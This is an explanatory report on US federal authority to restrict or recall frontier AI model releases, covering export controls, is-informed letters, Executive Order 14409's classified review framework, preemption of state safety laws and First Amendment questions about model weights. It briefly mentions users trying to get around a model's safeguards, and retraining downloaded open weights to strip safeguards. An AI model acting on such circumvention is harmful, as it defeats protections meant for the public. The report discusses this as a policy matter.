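# Federal limits on releasing frontier AI models for national security, and how they fit with state safety laws

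## What the federal government and the states can each control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, though the exact threshold differs from law to law. In the United States, the same model can now fall under both federal and state authority. Federal officials may delay its public release or have it withdrawn on national security grounds. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require its developer to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected to the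 recall of a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### How a model reaches its users

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). What a government can do about a model therefore depends a good deal on who holds the weights.

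Before a frontier model's public release, its weights sit on the developer's servers, and only the company's staff and some invited testers use it. A government can ask to test the model at this stage, require protection against theft, or restrict which employees may handle the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that restricting employees would fall on foreign researchers, including some whom the company may need to fix the faults that worry officials.

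Customers usually get remote access. They send prompts over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers, so customers never receive the weights. Because the developer runs the model, it can monitor use, set rate limits, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability. Anthropic, for instance, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer can also choose who gets access. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

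A government can most easily restrict a model that people use remotely, because one order to the company that runs it can cut off every user. Anthropic received the June 12 order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and withdrew both models within hours.

Some developers instead let anyone download a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such models "open-weight" and stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once released. Anyone with a copy can train it further to remove its safeguards, without the developer seeing. Any repair the developer makes reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.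 They add that the largest models need so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

A government that wants to keep a model's weights from spreading has to act before the developer posts them for download. Afterwards, it can prosecute someone who misuses a copy, but no order to the developer can retrieve the copies already downloaded.

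The state laws' duties to publish and report apply to the developer as a company, so a state can enforce them without controlling the model's weights or who has access to them.

### Export licensing

The Commerce Department issued the June 12 order under export control law, which consists of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the detailed rules made under it, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls, which mainly cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses.

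According to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the regulations cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made products that contain US technology or derive from it. They exclude most "published" technology and software, meaning material that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from an open website. However, BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

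An item can be subject to the export rules without needing a license. National Law Review describes a license as official authorization from BIS to export something that cannot be exported freely. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, each under a classification number. Other items covered by the rules are labeled EAR99 and mostly ship without a license.

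An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the country, but it can also take place inside the United States. A "deemed export" occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows controlled design files to an engineer from India who is in the United States on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a license. US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons for this purpose.

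"Release" here covers inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, and spoken or written exchanges of either. This differs from releasing a model to the public. Lawyers disagree over whether answering a customer's prompt counts as a release in this sense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally sets license requirements in published rules that apply to everyone. It can also impose one on a single company by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for a stated transaction. Each letter sets out which items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply, according to the bureau's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). The letter binds only its recipient, but a recipient that goes ahead without the license faces the same administrative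 or criminal penalties as for any other export violation.

Particular provisions of the EAR authorize these letters, and each has its own conditions. For example, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notify a company individually where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other listed countries. BIS reviews the resulting applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement to apply comes close to a ban.

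Before 2026 BIS had used the letters mostly for hardware. In 2022 it sent them to chip companies ahead of a public rule, issued that October, on sales to China, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. The publication also quoted a lawyer's complaint that the letters reached items on no control list and did not treat everyone equally. The government does not publish them, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that they often come before broader public restrictions. The June 12 order was a letter of this type. It became public only because Bloomberg printed it four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

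### Which instruments bind a company

Washington has acted on frontier models through several kinds of instrument, and they differ in legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Everyone within its terms | ECRA; California's frontier AI law, SB 53 |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Everyone within its terms | The EAR |
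| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies; a company only where the law gives the President power over it | Executive Order 14409 |
| Informal request | Any official | Nobody | A call asking a developer to postpone a launch |

An is-informed letter binds its recipient as a regulation would, because the EAR authorize it and attach penalties to it. A recipient can argue in court that BIS has exceeded its authority under the EAR and ECRA, but ignoring the letter before a court agrees carries a serious risk of penalties.

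Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, does not bind AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks under the order, all assigned to federal bodies. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it, but a company can decline without breaking the law.

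A developer may still hesitate to refuse a federal request to fix or withdraw a model, because refusing may lead to export controls. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or pull the model, and they turned to export controls after the company refused. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the resulting federal approach as a "shadow AI policy", made case by case and with few published standards.

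The federal government can also refuse to buy a developer's products. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which limits the use of a company's products in military systems and contracts. Such a decision can lose a developer business and worry its other customers, but it does not prohibit the developer from offering its model to the public.

### When federal law displaces state law

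Under the Constitution, federal law is supreme and can displace state law. This displacement is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into express preemption and two implied forms, field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. For example, the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 bars states from penalizing employers of unauthorized workers except through licensing and similar laws.

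Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause, when nobody could obey both laws at once or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. Arizona made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to work, whereas Congress had chosen to penalize employers instead. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the state law as "an obstacle to the regulatory system Congress chose," as quoted by Bona Law. Cases where nobody could obey both laws are rarer. The Court illustrated this kind of conflict in a 1963 case with a federal rule against marketing avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule against marketing those with less than 8 percent.

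Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add even rules that agree with the federal ones. In the 2012 case the Court held that Arizona could not add its own penalty for failing to carry federal registration papers, because Congress had taken over the whole field of registering noncitizens. Field preemption does not extend to all of immigration law, although LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* treats it that way. A year earlier, the Court had let Arizona revoke the business licenses of employers who knowingly hired unauthorized workers. The LegiSource article is more accurate in noting that, where states have traditionally legislated, courts presume Congress meant to leave their laws standing unless it clearly intended otherwise.

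The dormant commerce clause can defeat a state law even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it excessively. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978) to strike down New Jersey's ban on garbage from other states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states.

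### Timeline of main events

- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which puts some model weights under export control.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 29, 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.
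- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, the state's law for frontier developers.
- **January 2026:** The House passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.
- **February 27, 2026:** President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- **March 26, 2026:** A federal judge in California temporarily blocks that directive.
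- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 9, 2026:** Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models.
- **Late June 2026:** The department lets Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
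- **June 30, 2026:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **August 1, 2026:** Deadline for federal agencies to set up the review framework under Executive Order 14409.
- **September 25, 2026:** A federal appeals court upholds one of the Defense Department's supply chain designations of Anthropic.

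## Earlier export controls on code: encryption in the 1990s and model weights in 2025

The Commerce Department controlled the export of software long before the June 12 order. In the 1990s Americans needed a government license to post encryption programs on the internet, and two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued for the right to publish theirs. In January 2025 the department created an export control on the weights of the most advanced AI models, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The encryption cases are the closest precedent for requiring a license to publish a model's weights, and lawyers on both sides of the AI debate rely on them.

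### Encryption software as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US officials feared that strong encryption would hide the communications of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence. The State Department therefore treated encryption software as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for exporting weapons.

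As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in a set of English instructions. Source code is program text that programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license under these rules for all three. After he sued, it dropped its claim over the paper, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

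In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which brought them under the EAR. The EAR still treated encryption more strictly than other software. Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, and the usual exception for publicly available software did not apply. Exporting source code on a floppy disk required a license, even though exporting the same code on paper did not.

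Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

### What the courts held in *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Bernstein won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine, and the National Security Agency wanted to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". The court responded that people also write source code for other people to read,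 and that a text does not lose constitutional protection just because it also has a practical function.

The panel then found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay decisions indefinitely and faced no review by a judge. It reached this result even though the rules covered only exports, because losing a foreign audience also burdens a speaker.

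The opinion left open two questions that matter for AI models. The judges expressed no view on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. They also did not decide whether an immediate threat to national security could justify requiring a license, because the government had not argued that Snuffle posed one.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, when it voted on September 30, 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The larger panel never ruled, and accounts differ on how the case ended. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his code, while Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government withdrew the case. Judges still cite the opinion's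 reasoning, though no court has to follow it.

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its encryption controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled code.

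In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Unlike the Ninth Circuit panel, it did not find the licensing system unconstitutional. It indicated that a court should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly reduce it. The court added that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange, but found the evidence insufficient to decide whether it did in this case.

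By then the Commerce Department had already loosened its rules. Since January 2000 it had let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license, provided they told the government where to find it. Most other encryption software in electronic form still needed a license. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules. The main fight over encryption therefore ended with a change of policy, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether code is speech.

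### Files for 3D-printed guns

A later dispute concerned computer files much closer to working machinery than Snuffle was. In 2012 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files from which anyone with a 3D printer could make a working plastic gun. The State Department warned in May 2013 that the group might have exported weapons data without permission. The group took the files down and sued in 2015.

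The district court refused to suspend the rules during the case, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal. The appeals judges compared the harms on each side without deciding whether the files were speech. They reasoned that keeping the rules in place during the case would limit the group's rights only temporarily, whereas files posted during a suspension would stay in circulation permanently. The same reasoning would favor the government in an early hearing about model weights.

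The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and approved the files for public release. In 2020 it issued a rule transferring control over most such files to the Commerce Department. The rule took full effect in 2021, after litigation in another state, and by then Defense Distributed had sued again. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims against the State Department as moot because it no longer regulated the files. The Commerce Department was not a party. Nearly eight years after its first lawsuit, the group had no final decision on its free-speech claim, and the Commerce Department's controls on gun files remained in place.

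### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, made AI model weights a separate export-controlled item. BIS issued it on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and published it two days later. The rule also limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy.

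BIS gave the weights a new classification number, 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), training computation served as a stand-in for capability, and lawyers expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. The requirement applied to transfers of the weights themselves. Whether remote access to a model is also an export is a separate dispute.

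An exporter formally needed a license for every destination in the world, but the exceptions and whether an application was likely to be approved depended on the destination country and on where the companies involved had their headquarters.

| Group | Countries | Treatment of controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany | Companies based here could generally send and receive weights without applying for a license |
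| Tier 2 | Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some NATO members | BIS would presume denial, but a Tier 1 company could send weights to a facility that met set security standards |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms restrictions | BIS would presume denial, and the exception did not apply |

The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export controls. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it outside the United States.

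Published weights needed no license, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that BIS judged the economic and social benefits of open models to outweigh their risks for the time being. BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model instead. A developer that published a strong model could therefore free some of its competitors' models from control.

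### Whether the rule is still law

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that its tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections mainly concern the chip limits and the ranking of countries, and the announcement did not make a detailed case against controlling weights.

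Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries (quoted in Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). He told enforcement staff not to apply the old rule. The department planned to publish a formal notice of the rescission and issue a replacement later (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

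As of May 2026, the rule had not been legally rescinded, though many accounts describe it as rescinded. An agency must issue a new regulation to repeal an existing one, and BIS had not done so. In February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

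The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the position at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request and issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO treated the planned repeal as unfinished because the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The order not to enforce the rule, however, was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted the order.

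So the control on weights had not been repealed, but BIS was not enforcing it. In principle, BIS could start applying it again by reversing an instruction to its own staff, without drafting a new category for weights.

### Are model weights expression?

The AI Diffusion Rule avoided a constitutional dispute by not restricting published weights. A rule that required a license to publish them would face the argument that publishing weights is a form of expression, and that requiring developers to get a license first is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on expression before it takes place. On this argument, the license requirement is unconstitutional unless it comes with strict safeguards.

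People who argue that publishing model weights is speech start from the encryption cases. Researchers publish weights so that others can study a model and build on it, much as Bernstein published Snuffle to demonstrate a method. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Lawfare published a broader argument that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", because of how developers make them and what they are made of.

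Rozenshtein disagrees. A trained programmer could read Snuffle's source code, which took up fewer than four printed pages. A model's weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret without running the model or analyzing it by computer. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights aren't speech just because an expert can learn from them, and he borrows an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would cover almost every object and action.

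Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organizations and favor licensing, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. In fact, the panel left that question open, so its opinion supports neither side on this point.

A First Amendment challenge could also rest on the rights of the people who use a model. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and that a ban on using AI models might fail for the same reason. But he points out that most people use models remotely and don't need the weights. His argument is less convincing for researchers who have to inspect or retrain a model themselves.

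Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, because neither the company nor the user has thought of or endorsed them. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies, with less force, when the government regulates tools that help people speak. Mark and Scher, by contrast, think that text a person produces with a model probably counts as that person's own speech.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves. The users' interests are harder to dismiss, and a court could rely on them to review a license without deciding that the weights are speech.

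### Is a license a prior restraint?

US courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found the government's case strong enough and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

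A forecast of what a model might do would rarely meet that standard. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system would not need to meet it, because developers could publish once they had approval. They call such a system an administrative prior restraint and expect courts to accept it if the procedure is fair. They think the Pentagon Papers standard would apply to an outright ban or to an order classifying AI research as secret.

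How closely a court reviews a licensing restriction also depends on what triggers it. A threshold such as 10^26 operations doesn't depend on what a model writes, so a court would probably call it content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. But Mark and Scher think that if officials refused a license because a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, a court might see that as regulating content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

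The government can sometimes win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it ban training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. *The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the law when it presents strict scrutiny as the settled rule for code. The Sixth Circuit discussed the lower standard in Junger's case, and in 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

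### What safeguards would a court require?

The main precedent on safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor may delay expression only for a short, fixed period, and must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The court must then decide quickly. Judges have since disagreed about whether the government must always start the lawsuit itself. Other cases require clear standards for granting or refusing a license, so that officials cannot refuse one just because they dislike the speaker.

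The encryption rules of the 1990s did not meet the *Freedman* requirements for a time limit and judicial review. A license requirement for publishing weights would stand a better chance in court if the law named the dangerous capabilities that justify refusal, set a deadline for the decision and gave the developer a prompt hearing before a judge. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) offers a possible exception, because the Court did not require the *Freedman* procedure for a content-neutral permit to use a park. A license based purely on computing power might qualify for this exception, but officials could not count on it.

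*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That question matters much less if a government follows this advice, because it can then regulate weights without first establishing that they are not speech.

The strongest reply comes from Rozenshtein's earlier position. If weights are no more speech than a padlock is, the Constitution does not require these safeguards for publishing them, and Congress could license weights as it licenses other dangerous goods. The safeguards would also require officials to produce evidence by a deadline, perhaps about a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure. If they miss the deadline and the developer publishes the weights, they cannot undo the release.

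Vagle's approach still looks safer for a legislature. *Freedman* allows a short hold while officials decide, so a deadline would not have to force them to approve a model they have not tested. A court could strike down a system without safeguards in the first lawsuit, leaving no control at all. Mark and Scher, who want tight restrictions, likewise advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models a high level of protection.

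Such a system faces legal obstacles besides free speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new statute before an agency runs one, because judges look for clear authority from Congress behind decisions of great economic and political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

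### Why controls fail once weights are public

Publication weakens export controls in law as well as in practice. The EAR excludes most published software, so once a developer puts a model's weights on an open website, anyone can normally send a copy abroad without a license. The Harvard Law Review links this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information.

BIS could write an exception for weights, as it has for gun files and some encryption software. That would bring on the constitutional challenge described above, and it would help only before the weights were first posted. In the *Progressive* case, for example, the government had a court order against the magazine but dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with the information, because there was nothing left to protect.

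An American license also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing its own model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since BIS can stop a shipment of hardware and nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. Controls on chips can slow the training of new open models and limit how many people can run the largest ones, but they do little about smaller models that run on computers people already own.

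## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Selected partners used it to secure their own software through a program called Project Glasswing. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. OpenAI had a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Trump administration, which had resisted most proposals for AI rules, issued Executive Order 14409 in response to models that could find and exploit serious flaws on their own.

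Such a model can help a bank find and patch security flaws in its systems, but it can also help a criminal exploit them. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. The order keeps that head start but gives the government access before the defenders.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a secret test for dangerous models and a voluntary arrangement for examining them early. Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security share the work. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

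Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score models. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.

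The designation depends only on cyber capability. The text sets no criterion for the amount of computing power used in training, which triggered the AI Diffusion Rule, or for a model's usefulness in making biological weapons. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

Section 3(b) describes three voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development would be covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's intellectual property and guard against leaks and misuse by insiders. Finally, it can work with the government to select trusted partners for early access, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. Another section of the order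 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models for defense. The order has no procedure for when the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary, accordingly describes the review as an "early look" at security risks.

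The disclaimer has limited force because it covers only the powers that section 3 might create. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after the signing. Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to hand over a model could not sue under section 3(c). Whether the system amounts to licensing in practice depends on how officials have used it, above all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

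### When the 30 days end

The government's 30-day period ends when trusted partners are due to get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage that follows. If a developer planned to release a covered model to banks as trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the 30-day period would start around September 1, two months before the public release.

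Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's text, calls the window "exclusive access" in its *Complaint* (2026). The order does not use the word "exclusive." Outside partners have to wait, but section 3 does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model in the meantime.

The Congressional Research Service identifies several ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Developers that take part also face risks. Officials may question them about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Federal systems would then hold a concentration of sensitive material, making them an attractive target for hackers.

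### The May draft and the dispute over who reviews models

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. He called it off after technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. He explained that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised order 12 days later.

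The May draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, three times as long as the signed order allows. Leading developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day hold could have lasted until a competitor's next model was ready. The shorter window makes that less likely but gives officials less time to test.

Officials were still discussing the order's legal basis after the canceled ceremony. The government has acknowledged a seven-page draft dated May 24 that includes a discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The draft is on a list of withheld records summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot see what changed in those last days.

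The administration also disagreed about who should review models and how much of that work to make public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

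The Commerce Department was a plausible choice for this role because its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after public release. Under the order, NIST is only one of the bodies that the three lead departments consult. The NSA director decides which models are covered, so an intelligence agency makes the main judgment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier NIST agreements did not guarantee public reporting either.

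### What is known about the framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. According to the government's list of withheld records, the document is seven pages long, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," and dated July 31.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies and Meta were still waiting to see the details on the morning of August 4. Both accounts can be true if officials changed the draft or had shown the companies only part of it.

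The White House went through the finished version with companies later that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, also sent staff, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what the finished version contained.

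Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. Citing them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

If that account is right, the framework departs from the order. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons or anything else officials consider dangerous. Section 3 also makes no exception for open models. Developers therefore have to guess where the NSA has set its secret threshold and how officials will interpret "national security risks", which is undefined.

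During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of everyone who did. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the framework restricts the company more than the order does, and it could keep engineers from using a model just when officials find a problem that needs fixing.

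Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. Testing a later version tells reviewers more about the final product but leaves the company less time to fix problems. None of the people who spoke to Axios said what happens if reviewers object to a model.

They also could not say whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond to Axios. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

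Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. A company near the boundary may have to choose whether to join without having seen the terms. Early access also matters commercially to the partners that receive it. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warn that officials may be quietly deciding "who gets a head start in the AI race".

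### Why open models are outside it

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. This is an odd gap for a pre-release review, which is most useful for models that developers cannot recall.

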